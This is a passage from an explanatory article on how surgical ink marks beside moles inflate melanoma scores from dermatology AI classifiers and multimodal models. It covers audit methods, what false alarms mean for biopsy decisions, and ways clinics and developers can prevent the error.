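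The diffusion model that generates the pairs might also alter the lesion slightly when it adds ink, just as other features changed when Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation. Using real ink on real skin avoids this problem but requires a patient and photographs taken before and after marking.

Jin and Ghassemi also filtered pictures by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in colour and brightness over a broad area, while high frequencies are fine details, such as edges and single hairs. They found that low-frequency features were essential for predicting melanoma. A pen line has sharp edges, but a thick line or a cluster of dots also leaves a violet patch when the picture is blurred. A classifier that depends on broad areas of colour could therefore respond to ink without detecting a line.

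In another comparison, Jin and Ghassemi found that networks trained on whole pictures did better than networks trained on only the lesion or only the background. Cropping away the surroundings improved results in the Heidelberg study, but that study cropped the pictures given to an already trained network, not the pictures used for training. Networks trained on whole pictures may also do better because they learned shortcuts that still work on test pictures from the same collection.

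### Why a small average effect can hide many false alarms

Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl found much milder effects in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*. They made templates of common artifacts and pasted them onto pictures from HAM10000. They then tested three types of network. ResNet-34 classifies the picture as a whole, Faster R-CNN puts a box around each object it finds, and Mask R-CNN also marks each object's pixels.

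The measure of performance was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a model's diagnoses of a condition that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. With artifacts on every test picture, the area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, 0.045 for Faster R-CNN and only 0.011 for Mask R-CNN. The changes became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test pictures had artifacts.

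These figures combine several kinds of artifact, so the effect of ink alone could be larger or smaller. They also don't rule out a sharp rise in false alarms, because the precision-recall area, like the AUC, depends on how the network ranks lesions and not on how many nevi cross a fixed threshold.

The 40% figure may also explain why developers can miss the problem. In the ISIC archive, about 2.3% of nevus pictures have ink. If ink lowers specificity by 38 points, as it did in Heidelberg, then specificity on a test collection with that share of marked nevi would fall by only about 0.9 points (2.3% of 38), which looks like ordinary variation between tests. A clinic that marks every mole before photographing it would see the full 38-point drop.

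Katsch and colleagues also trained networks on biased datasets, where they had pasted artifacts only onto images of certain diagnoses. This training reduced performance too, as we would expect if the networks had learned to associate the artifacts with those diagnoses.

### Searching thousands of words for a shortcut

The models discussed so far return scores for a fixed list of diagnoses. A large multimodal model instead takes images and text and answers in words, so a user can show it a photograph and ask whether the lesion is malignant. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for the visual features behind such answers. They tested up to 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms, and examined whichever ranked highest, rather than starting with a suspicion about ink.

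Visual concept ranking begins with a separate program, OpenCLIP, which rates how well a word matches a picture. For example, a photograph of a tattooed arm should get a high rating for "tattoo". OpenCLIP rates every skin photograph for every word, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand.

The researchers then give the same photographs to the model they are auditing and record its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally before producing the next word. For each word in the vocabulary, they fit a linear regression that predicts OpenCLIP's rating from these activations. The regression weights define a direction, **v**. Moving the activations in this direction makes them more like the activations for pictures that match the word.

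Finally, they calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the model's tendency to answer "malignant". If *S* is the logarithm of the probability of that answer and **a**ᵢ stands for the activations for picture *i*, the importance of the word is

ψ = (1/*N*) · Σ ∇*S*(**a**ᵢ) · **v**,

where ∇*S* is the gradient, the list of slopes of *S* with respect to each activation, and the sum runs over all *N* pictures. A positive ψ means that the concept pushes the model towards "malignant". The Heidelberg heat maps used the same kind of slope, but for pixels instead of internal activations, and they ignored its sign. Running the method on 328 photographs took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, even with 20,000 words.

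Janizek and colleagues checked the method by training models on artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they controlled how strongly each feature predicted the label. They compared ψ with the actual change in the model's answer when a feature was present. The correlation was 0.53 overall and exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom), so it is unlikely to show whether ink on a mole affects a model differently from ink beside it.

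Janizek and colleagues also tested whether the pictures used for the audit could mislead their method. For example, an auditor might test a model that ignores ink on pictures from a clinic that marks most melanomas and few nevi. The model will give high scores to many marked pictures because they show melanomas, and an auditor who looks only at correlations will wrongly conclude that the model responds to ink. The researchers built a harder version of this problem with the shapes, in which a feature associated with the negative label in training was associated with the positive label in the audit pictures. Their method gave the correct direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation alone.

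### "Tattoo" and "purpura"

Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using clinical photographs from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection. Two of the concepts that pushed the model towards "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (purple or red spots caused by bleeding into the skin).

Both names were wrong. The researchers found blue and purple pen marks in the photographs that matched each direction most strongly. OpenCLIP had rated the photographs for the words in its vocabulary, and the two names were apparently the closest matches for surgical ink. Anyone who relied on the names alone could have concluded that the model mistakes bruises for cancer.

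To test the ink directly, they used another image generator, Gemini 3, to make close-ups of skin without a lesion. They added four dark purple dots at random positions and compared the probability of "malignant" with and without the dots. They tested both light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II, on a six-step scale of how skin responds to sun) and dark skin (types V and VI).

They also tested two prompts, one with no example pictures and one that began with 16 correctly labeled photographs (4 malignant and 12 benign), balanced between light and dark skin. The second approach is called in-context learning, because the examples can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

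| Skin | Example pictures in the prompt | Ink-related concept significant | Dots raised "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | none | yes | yes |
| Light | 16 | no | no |
| Dark | none | yes | yes |
| Dark | 16 | yes | yes |

The dots had an effect in exactly the three settings predicted from the concept ranking. This agreement is better evidence than either test alone, because a general tendency to answer "malignant" whenever something odd appears would not by itself explain the exception for light skin.

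### What the dots can and cannot show

Janizek and colleagues plot the size of the change but do not state it as a number. They measure it as the change in the logarithm of the probability of "malignant", which does not convert directly into false alarms. An increase of 0.69 doubles the probability, whether from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8, but only the second would be likely to change a diagnosis.

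The measure also leaves out the probability of "benign". A language model divides its probability among all the words it could produce next, so both diagnoses can become more likely at once. If "malignant" went from 0.10 to 0.20 while "benign" went from 0.30 to 0.60, the measure would show a doubling, but "benign" would still be three times as likely. Comparing the ratio of the two probabilities before and after adding the dots would show whether the model had shifted toward one diagnosis.

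The model may have learned to associate surgical ink with cancer, but it may also have mistaken the dots for dark moles. The pictures contained no lesion, and the prompt is an unfinished sentence about "this lesion", so a round, dark purple dot on plain skin was the most obvious candidate. Testing brown and green dots would help distinguish between these explanations, as coloured lines would for Moleanalyzer-Pro. The Heidelberg photographs were closer to clinical practice because they always showed a real mole with the ink beside it.

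The size of the dots matters too. Each had a radius of 30 pixels, so four that did not overlap would cover about 11,300 pixels. That is 1% of a picture 1,024 pixels square, but 23% of a picture 224 pixels square, the size the model received. The result is more surprising if the researchers added the dots before shrinking the pictures.

They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recording how much the average varies. They had made ten copies of each picture by slightly rotating, shifting or cropping it. Ten copies of one patch of skin carry less information than pictures of ten different patches, so the error bars will be too narrow if the resampling treated the copies as independent.

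Even with these limits, the experiment bears on why ink raises scores. OpenFlamingo's developers trained it on general pictures and text from the web, not on a clinic's collection of diagnosed moles. It may have learned to associate ink with cancer from medical pictures and their captions, or it may respond to ink as it does to pigment, which would not require medical pictures in its training data. In either case, the problem is not confined to networks trained on labelled dermoscopic images.

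### Why would examples change the effect for light skin only?

Janizek and colleagues suggest that pen marks may be distributed differently among the example pictures of light and dark skin. The prompt has 16 examples, about eight of each, so a few pictures could make a difference. If two benign moles on light skin had ink beside them and none on dark skin did, the prompt would contain evidence that an inked mole on light skin can be benign. Counting the marks in the examples would show whether the distribution differs, and swapping marked examples for unmarked ones would test whether that affects the model's answers.

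The examples also made the model more accurate for dark skin, even though the dots still had an effect there, and less accurate for light skin, even though the effect disappeared. Janizek and colleagues chose the model partly because Xu and others had earlier found the same pattern in GPT-4o, a commercial model.

A model can therefore stop responding to ink without becoming more accurate. One possible reason is that ink is a useful clue in this image collection. If doctors had marked malignant lesions more often than benign ones, a model that stopped using the marks would score worse, even though it had become less likely to raise a false alarm over a marked mole. The opposite result for dark skin shows that something else must also have changed.

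The more practical finding for product testers is that a multimodal model's response to ink depends on the prompt, so the model may pass a test with one set of instructions and fail it with another. A conventional CNN always gives the same image the same score, so the results of one ink experiment hold for that version of the program.

OpenFlamingo-3B is also far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, which may respond to ink more, less or not at all. Janizek and colleagues could not run their ranking on commercial models because it requires access to a model's gradients. The dot test doesn't, so anyone who can send pictures to a commercial model can run it by adding ink to some of the pictures and comparing the answers.

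### How reliable are lists of concepts?

A concept audit can identify a plausible concept that the model does not use. To measure this risk, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which left no real link between appearance and diagnosis to learn. When they audited these classifiers by editing pictures, they still found statistically significant responses to dermoscopic features. Significance alone therefore does not show that a classifier has learned something meaningful about a feature. Comparing the size of the response with that of the shuffled classifiers was more informative.

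The dots are stronger evidence than the ranking of "tattoo" and "purpura" because they changed the picture itself. For the ranking, Janizek and colleagues repeated their calculation on resampled sets of pictures and tested whether each concept's average importance differed from zero. They required a P value below 0.05 divided by the number of concepts, or 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. But resampling the same pictures more often only makes the average of the repeats more precise. Almost any concept with a non-zero score would therefore eventually pass, even though no evidence had been added.

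Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how an audit can flag an artifact by mistake. They trained a skin cancer classifier on ISIC pictures, then audited it with pictures to which they had added a microscope lens, an artifact absent from the training data. As they added the lens to more of the melanomas in the audit pictures, its importance as estimated by a linear probe, a common method, rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested, although its true importance was zero. Their own method, which accounts for correlations between the concepts and the diagnosis, gave an estimate below 1%.

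A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. Janizek and colleagues also test whether changing the activations would change the network's answer, so their method should be less likely to list a concept that the network doesn't use, as their experiment with shapes suggests. Auditors should still check a listed concept as they would a heat map, by adding ink to some images and comparing the scores.

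Image-text models can also help auditors examine the training pictures. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes a tool that rates skin pictures for concepts, much as OpenCLIP does. In its results, lesions with orange stickers beside them were mostly benign. This fits what Reimers and colleagues reported about the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, but it neither supports nor weakens the case against ink. Searching a company's private training collection for "purple pen mark" in the same way could provide the missing counts in an afternoon, although someone would need to check a sample by eye, given what OpenCLIP matched with "purpura".

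### Products on sale

The Heidelberg group has continued to test market-approved software for other weaknesses. It has studied measuring scales and camera rotation, and *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, by Sies, Winkler and colleagues, examines the dark edges that some lenses leave around a picture. These experiments don't show whether later versions of Moleanalyzer-Pro still respond to ink as the 2018 version did. FotoFinder's 2024 manual excludes lesions with markings nearby, which could mean that the problem remains or only that the company is being cautious.

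Retesting would take little work, because the photographs of the 107 nevi already exist. But a developer could have added those photographs, or similar ones, to the training data after the problem became public, so a good result on the original pairs might reflect training on those moles. A fair retest would use the old pairs to compare results with those from 2018, and a new set of moles, marked in several colours and shapes, to test whether any improvement carries over.

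An audit of five classifiers that the Allen School described in 2024 provides some indirect evidence about other products. It included two phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and an early version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier later approved for use in Europe. According to Rahman and colleagues, the audit found that the classifiers used the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. A classifier that responds to the surrounding skin could also respond to ink on it, but only a test with ink would show whether these classifiers do.

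Commercial tools can also fail badly for reasons that may be unrelated to ink. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports on a Northwestern Medicine study, published on 1 December 2026, that tested ten phone apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None of the apps met the accuracy benchmarks for both detecting suspicious lesions and clearing benign ones. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, told the programme that one app had missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. The interval formula applied to the 23 Heidelberg melanomas gives an upper limit of about 16% for that app's true sensitivity.

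ABC News does not mention pen marks in the photographs, so its figures can't show whether ink contributed to the false alarms. Ink probably doesn't explain the missed melanomas, because it raised scores in the Heidelberg study. If doctors marked some of the lesions before photographing them, an app that responds to ink might have detected more melanomas than it would in photographs the same patients took at home, which usually have no surgical ink. The researchers could test for an effect by comparing each app's results on marked and unmarked lesions, or better, by photographing some lesions both with and without ink.

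## What does the error mean for patients and for a second opinion?

A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation. How often this happens depends partly on how rare melanoma is among the lesions a clinic photographs. The Heidelberg study had fewer than five nevi for each melanoma, but a clinic that checks every mole on every patient sees many more nevi per melanoma.

### Twenty melanomas among a thousand lesions

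Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 lesions through the program, and 20 are melanomas and 980 are not. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* to these lesions.

| | Unmarked | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 156 | 531 | 27 |
| Share of alarms that are melanoma | 11% | 4% | 42% |
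| False alarms per melanoma detected | 8 | 27 | 1.4 |

Ink on every lesion adds 375 false alarms and finds at most one more melanoma.

Whether an alarm justifies a biopsy depends on how many needless biopsies a doctor will accept to avoid missing a cancer. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, explain that a doctor who sets the threshold for biopsy at a 5% risk of melanoma is treating one missed melanoma as equal in harm to 19 unnecessary biopsies. By that standard, an alarm justifies a biopsy on an unmarked lesion, where the risk is 11%, but not on a marked one, where it is 4%, unless something else about the lesion is worrying. A doctor who doesn't know about the effect of ink would treat the two alarms alike.

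These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The Heidelberg nevi were plainly benign, whereas the 980 benign lesions in a real clinic would include odd-looking moles and other growths that the program might flag even without ink. The sensitivities come from only 23 melanomas. The cropped column is especially uncertain because its specificity is based on three false alarms among 107 nevi. Across the confidence interval for that specificity, as the number of false alarms rises from 10 to 77, the share of alarms that are melanoma falls from 67% to 21%.

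### How much should an alarm change a doctor's mind?

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the rate of alarms among melanomas divided by the rate among benign lesions:

LR = sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

A positive result multiplies the odds of melanoma by a number called the likelihood ratio. This ratio is about 6 (0.957/0.159) for unmarked lesions, 1.8 (1/0.542) for marked ones, and about 36 for cropped ones.

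| Risk before the result | After an alarm, unmarked | After an alarm, with ink | After an alarm, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 4% | 42% |
| 17% | 55% | 27% | 88% |
| 50% | 86% | 65% | 97% |

The first row repeats the thousand-lesion example. The second is closer to a specialist's decision about a suspicious lesion. In Marchetti and colleagues' study, dermatologists had already chosen every lesion for biopsy, and 95 of 603 (16%) were melanomas. At that rate, melanoma is more likely than not after an alarm on an unmarked lesion, but the probability is roughly one in four after an alarm on a marked lesion.

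A benign result on a marked lesion is still reassuring. Even if sensitivity were 85.7%, the lower end of its confidence interval, a benign result would reduce a 17% risk of melanoma to about 6%.

### Counting one suspicion twice

A doctor can combine a prior estimate with the program's result in this way only if the two are independent among lesions with the same diagnosis. For example, the program must be no more likely to flag a nevus that worried the doctor than one that did not.

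When doctors mark the lesions that worry them, the ink makes the program's opinion depend partly on theirs. For example, a doctor hears that a mole has grown, outlines it, photographs it and asks the program for a second opinion. The outline raises the score, so part of what looks like new evidence is the doctor's original suspicion.

In the invented collection, ink was six times as common beside melanomas as beside nevi. Suppose a doctor's examination suggests a 20% risk of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 4, and the mole's appearance gives the network no evidence either way. The network still multiplies the odds by six because of the ink. If the doctor treated this as independent evidence, their estimate would rise to 60%, or odds of 6 to 4. The risk is still 20%, because the doctor's first estimate already included the reason for marking the mole.

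Accuracy measured across a whole clinic can hide the effect of markings. If doctors mark 60% of melanomas and 10% of nevi, and the program performs on marked and unmarked lesions as it did in Heidelberg, it would flag 98% of melanomas and 20% of nevi overall, a likelihood ratio of 5. Among marked lesions the ratio is only 1.8, so a doctor who applied the overall ratio to a marked lesion would greatly overestimate how strongly an alarm suggests melanoma.

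Doctors and classifiers share some mistakes even without ink. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a comparison on 72 lesions in which a CNN had a specificity of 78.8% and the average dermatologist 71%. When the CNN checked the lesions that dermatologists had called malignant, specificity rose to 90.3%, so both wrongly suspected 9.7% of the benign lesions. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 6.1% (29% of 21.2%).

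That check still removed two thirds of the dermatologists' false alarms. It would have removed fewer if the dermatologists had outlined in ink the lesions they suspected and the CNN had responded to ink as the Heidelberg program did.

### A mole that seems to have changed

The Heidelberg dermatologists first noticed the effect of ink at follow-up visits, where a false alarm can be especially persuasive because doctors take a changing mole more seriously than one that has always looked odd. If the program scores a mole at 0.001 one year and 0.981 the next, the mole will appear to have become malignant, although the only change may be an ink line on the skin beside it.

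Suppose a clinic photographs forty harmless moles on a patient's back without ink, and a year later a doctor numbers them with a surgical pen and photographs them again. At the Heidelberg rates, the program would change its classification of about 15 of them from benign to malignant. Zimmermann and colleagues measured ordinary variation with a newer version of the program, and at that rate only about three classifications would change, some in each direction.

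Other classifiers can also score the same lesion differently in pictures taken in the same setting. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, 24 of 79 lesions with repeat photographs (30%) received inconsistent verdicts at a score threshold of 0.209. Those photographs could differ in angle and magnification. A rise in score between two visits is therefore weak evidence that a lesion has changed, even when neither picture contains ink.

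Ink in the earlier picture could hide a real change. If a marked nevus scores 0.98 at the first visit, then becomes a melanoma and scores 0.98 without ink at the second, the scores will look stable. A doctor who rightly dismissed the first alarm might then dismiss the second. The Heidelberg study did not follow any lesion through such a change, but this could happen with any program whose scores respond as strongly to ink.

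### Melanomas without ink

A network that has learned to associate ink with melanoma may also treat the absence of ink as a sign that a lesion is harmless. In the invented collection, 40% of melanomas and 90% of nevi were unmarked, so the absence of ink multiplied the odds of melanoma by 0.44. A melanoma that scores 0.60 on appearance alone would score 0.40 without ink, and the program would miss it.

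Patients whose melanoma no doctor had suspected would be most at risk, and they have the most to gain from an independent opinion. FotoFinder's 2024 manual excludes lesions with markings nearby, so following it could even expose the weakness.

The Heidelberg study did not show this failure, since sensitivity was still 95.7% without ink. Adding digital ink raised the score of the one missed melanoma above the threshold, but a single lesion is very little evidence that the program relied on ink to find melanomas.

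The result doesn't rule out the risk for less obvious melanomas. Most of the unmarked melanomas scored high enough that their scores could drop somewhat and still stay above 0.5. For an early melanoma that scores just above the threshold, even a small drop could put it below. The program missed many melanomas in Queensland, where most were early, but Miller and colleagues' results do not connect those misses with the absence of ink.

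### What dermatologists do with the score

A false alarm leads to an operation only if the doctor acts on it. *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) tested how 22 dermatologists used Moleanalyzer-Pro with real patients. They examined 228 suspicious lesions (190 nevi and 38 melanomas) and recorded a diagnosis and a decision for each. They then saw the program's score and could change their minds.

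| | Dermatologists alone | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.2% | 100% |
| Specificity | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Nevi they chose to remove | 104 of 190 | 84 of 190 |

In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) report that the program alone had a sensitivity of 81.6% and a specificity of 88.9%. These percentages mean that the dermatologists at first missed six melanomas and the program missed seven, but the dermatologists missed none after seeing the scores. They must have kept to their own judgement, or even become more suspicious, when the program wrongly called a melanoma benign. The benefit came from combining two opinions with different mistakes, and ink would make those opinions more alike.

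It is unclear whether the dermatologists excluded marked lesions. Neither the study's abstract nor HCPLive's report for doctors, *Dermatologists Working with Convolutional Neural Networks Showed Improvement in Melanoma Identification*, mentions ink. Julia Winkler was first author of both this study and the 2019 ink experiment, so her group probably took care to keep ink out of the pictures. If so, the results show what the program can contribute when doctors photograph lesions properly, but not how doctors would respond to a false alarm caused by ink.

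Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues searched for prospective studies up to July 2025 and included 11, only one of which reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists assisted by AI. Their abstract gives the assisted sensitivity as 91.9%, but that is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their chart shows that the assisted dermatologists detected all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%.

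Marchetti and colleagues also showed dermatologists live scores from an open-source program called ADAE. The dermatologists then chose biopsy for 94% of lesions above the program's threshold and decided against it for 78% of those below. These choices were hypothetical, because every lesion was biopsied. Seeing the scores also raised the dermatologists' average estimate of melanoma risk from 20% to 24%, further from the true figure of 16%. Marchetti and colleagues broke down the program's accuracy by age, body site, lesion size and sun damage. They did not break it down by ink, although every patient had already consented to a biopsy and doctors often mark the skin at that stage.

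An older experiment shows more directly how dermatologists respond when the program is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) asked 12 dermatologists to classify 100 pictures each, first alone and later with a CNN's answer. When a dermatologist had been right and the CNN was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. Of all the switches, 72% were from benign to malignant.

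If dermatologists first correctly judged all 375 extra lesions in the thousand-lesion example to be harmless, then switched at that 39% rate, they would call about 146 of them malignant. The true number could be higher, because dermatologists in the experiment switched more often when the CNN was more confident. That CNN's confidence was usually low when it was wrong, but ink can push a harmless mole's score close to 1. But a doctor who sees the ink line in the picture and knows about the problem may disregard the score.

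A classifier can also do harm by agreeing with a doctor who is wrong. When dermatologists and the CNN were both wrong, the dermatologists almost never changed their diagnosis, and their average confidence rose from 62% to 70%. A doctor who mistakenly suspects a harmless mole and marks it could likewise become more confident if the mark causes a high score.

Dermatologists also seem readier to act on an alarm than on reassurance. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign if AI called it malignant. If AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that false alarms would add more biopsies than correct reassurance would prevent.

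The order of opinions also matters. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes an English hospital trust where AI assessed 1,230 referred lesions before a dermatologist saw the patient in person. For 711 of them, no other dermatologist reviewed the AI's assessment before that visit. In this arrangement, the hospital dermatologist cannot influence the AI by marking a suspicious lesion, although a family doctor could by marking the skin before the photograph.

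Randomized trials would show whether such scores change patient outcomes, and the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes them as still necessary. A Dutch trial described in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* randomly gave half of about 19,000 adults free access to a skin app for a year. Doctors confirmed melanoma in 0.26% of those with access and 0.31% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial tested an app for the public, whose own photographs seldom contain surgical ink, so it provides little evidence about dermatologists who photograph a mole after marking it.

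## How can a clinic or a developer prevent the error?

The Heidelberg group advises dermatologists to keep surgical ink out of dermoscopic images that a CNN will score. A clinic can do this with almost no extra effort by photographing each mole before marking the skin around it. Developers cannot count on every clinic to do this, and their own options take more work.

### Photograph first, then mark

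A doctor can take the close-up for the classifier before outlining or numbering the mole, then take a wider photograph that includes the ink. The surgeon uses the wider photograph to find the site. If the clinic later shares its close-ups with a developer, they contain no ink that could reveal which moles worried the doctor.

This order is harder to keep when one person chooses the moles and another photographs them. A doctor may put a dot beside six of a patient's forty moles so that an assistant knows which ones to photograph. The doctor can instead put each dot several centimetres away, with an arrow pointing to the mole, to keep the dot out of the close-up. Other patients arrive with a line that a family doctor drew. Wiping with alcohol should remove most of the ink, because alcohol dissolves gentian violet well. But rubbing can redden the skin, and the Heidelberg group compared only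 fresh ink with no ink and did not test the faint violet stain that wiping may leave.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei worry that dermatologists might perform worse without their visual aids. That concern applies to a ban on ink, but not to drawing the marks a minute later. The researchers also consider it highly unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to change habits, which is a good reason for developers not to leave the problem to users. But a single clinic only has to change its own routine, and even an imperfect routine helps. In the example of a clinic with 1,000 lesions, ink on every lesion added 375 false alarms. If staff forgot the rule for 5% of lesions, ink would add about 19.

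*DermAI*, by Bezerra, dos Santos and colleagues, describes a smartphone app, presented in 2026, that doctors at a university hospital in Pernambuco, Brazil, use to collect ordinary close-up photographs for training classifiers. Its guidance is to avoid marking the skin beforehand, centre the lesion on the screen and hold the phone about 5 cm away. A dermatologist later marks the lesion's centre on the stored picture and defines a circle around it, which replaces an ink circle on the skin.

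The app does not enforce the rule, because its automatic quality check does not cover ink. It checks for sharpness, blur, exposure and compression faults, and prompts the user for a new picture if the first is poor. Bezerra and colleagues also ran this check on an older public collection that contains ink markings and blurred pictures, removed the pictures that failed, and retrained their networks. Average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.2% on that collection but fell from 16.7% to 15.8% on a second outside collection. Since the check ignores ink, neither change is strong evidence about whether removing marked pictures helps.

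### What manufacturers and guidelines say about ink

The warnings that doctors and patients receive are easy to misread. FotoFinder's 2024 manual gives tattoos as the example of a marking that rules out a score, and a doctor who has just drawn a temporary line may not think the warning applies to it. The excluded zone, "an area of 30 mm", could mean 30 mm in every direction or a patch 30 mm wide. A line 20 mm from the centre of a small mole is inside the zone on the first reading but outside it on the second.

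FotoFinder expects some doctors to overlook the restrictions. Its list of foreseeable misuse includes requesting a score for a picture with body hair, a visible tattoo or a lesion of the wrong size. Doctors can set the program to calculate the score as soon as they open a picture. Showing the question "Is there ink in this picture?" on the screen at that moment would probably prevent more errors than a sentence in the manual.

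The *Instructions for use* for SkinVision, a phone app, exclude a lesion that "contains foreign matter", such as marker, tattoos or sunscreen. A literal reader could conclude that only ink on the lesion matters, but the Heidelberg false alarms came from ink beside it.

Such differences are unsurprising without a standard. Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues (2024) noted in *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence-based Software as Medical Device (SaMD)* that dermatology AI had no clear minimum requirements for what product labelling must include.

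*Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard for research publications. All 19 members of an ISIC working group approved its 25 items, one of which covers image artifacts and names pen markings as an example. The group wants developers to describe the artifacts in their data and how they are distributed, say whether they cropped or filtered the pictures, and state whether the test pictures resemble the training pictures in these respects.

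A developer who followed this advice would answer much of the question that FotoFinder's private training data leave open. But the checklist's artifact item does not require the share of pictures with ink for each diagnosis. A developer could satisfy it by reporting that 5% of all training pictures contain ink, without revealing whether most of those pictures are melanomas. The checklist is also voluntary guidance for people who write or review reports, and a company can sell a device without publishing a report.

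### How much skin can a crop keep?

When the only available picture has ink in it, someone can crop the ink out. Cropping by hand left only three false alarms in the Heidelberg study, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that it is slow and expensive because it needs an experienced dermatologist.

Even a careful square crop cannot always remove the ink while keeping the whole mole. Suppose a round mole is 6 mm wide and a doctor has drawn a circle 2 mm outside its edge, so that the ink is 5 mm from the centre. The distance from the centre of a square crop to its corners is √2 times half its width. To keep the corners clear of the ink, half the width must be less than 5/√2, or about 3.5 mm. The mole takes up 3 mm of that, which leaves about half a millimetre of skin on each side. With a 10 mm mole and the same 2 mm gap, the corners of the tightest possible square already touch the ink. The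 doctor must then leave some ink in the image or crop along a curve, which creates an artificial edge.

Software can crop images with less effort. Bezerra and colleagues' app keeps a central square, which works if the lesion is in the middle and the ink is near the edge of the image. A more complex program traces the lesion's border, a step called segmentation, and removes everything outside it. Ink makes the border harder to trace because a dark line close to a mole can look like part of it.

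The Heidelberg researchers warned in their later study of measuring scales that segmentation or other preprocessing could change an image in ways that prevent a CNN from classifying the lesion correctly. This happened to the classifiers that lost 19 points of specificity when a dermatologist's outlines replaced a program's. A developer who wants automatic cropping should therefore train the classifier on pictures cropped by the same software, then test the two together. A clinic that adds its own cropping tool to a finished product has no assurance that the classifier will work well on the cropped pictures.

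Neither method helps when ink lies on the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues make the same point about hair, gel bubbles and rulers, which often cross the lesion and remain after the surrounding skin is removed from the image. Software that painted over the ink would have to invent the pigment beneath it, which the classifier is supposed to assess. Wiping off the ink and taking another photograph is safer.

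### Detecting ink before the program gives a score

A program can check for ink before scoring the lesion and prompt for a new picture if it finds any. The doctor then decides whether to clean the skin, crop the picture or go without a score. Bezerra and colleagues' quality check already works this way for blur and poor exposure, so the same kind of network could also detect ink.

An imperfect detector can still prevent most of the false alarms that ink causes. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 benign lesions, 100 of them with ink, and its program responds to ink as the Heidelberg program did. Without a detector, ink causes about 38 extra false alarms. A detector that finds 90% of the marked pictures misses ten, which cause about four. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the clean pictures, staff have to recheck 45 pictures that have no ink.

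Detecting ink by colour alone is risky. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a colour rule to label ink in ISIC pictures, but checked the labels by hand. A rule tuned to violet can miss black or red ink and may flag the blue-grey veil of a melanoma. The program should therefore prompt the doctor to check the picture and never treat a flag as a reason to dismiss the lesion. A learned detector can use shape as well as colour, but Bissoto and colleagues' ink detector ranked pictures much less accurately on a second collection, so a developer would need to test any such detector on pictures from clinics that did not supply its training data.

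### Training a network to ignore ink

Developers can also leave the ink in the picture and change what the network learns from it. Balanced sampling, the mildest method, makes ink equally common with every diagnosis. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried a stronger correction called unlearning.

They needed a network with the fault before they could correct it. Moleanalyzer-Pro's training pictures are private, so they started with 35,574 public ISIC pictures. They deleted every benign picture with ink, so that all the remaining pictures with ink showed melanomas. They then added 20 copies of each of these melanoma pictures, altering each copy slightly at random.

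They then trained EfficientNet-B3, a general image classifier, on this collection and tested it on the Heidelberg pairs. Its AUC was 0.990 on the unmarked pictures and 0.902 on the marked ones. The commercial program's AUC had fallen from 0.969 to 0.922, so the artificial fault was somewhat worse than the original.

A network of this kind has shared layers, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and an output head, which turns the features into a diagnosis. Unlearning adds a second head that learns to detect ink from the same features. If it can, the diagnosis head could use that information too. During training, the second head gets better at detecting ink while the shared layers change to make detection harder. If this works, the features retain information about the lesion but little about the ink. The network can then diagnose new pictures without the second head.

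Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei compared two versions of this contest. In Learning Not to Learn, the shared layers minimise

*L*(diagnosis) − μ · *L*(ink) − λ · *H*,

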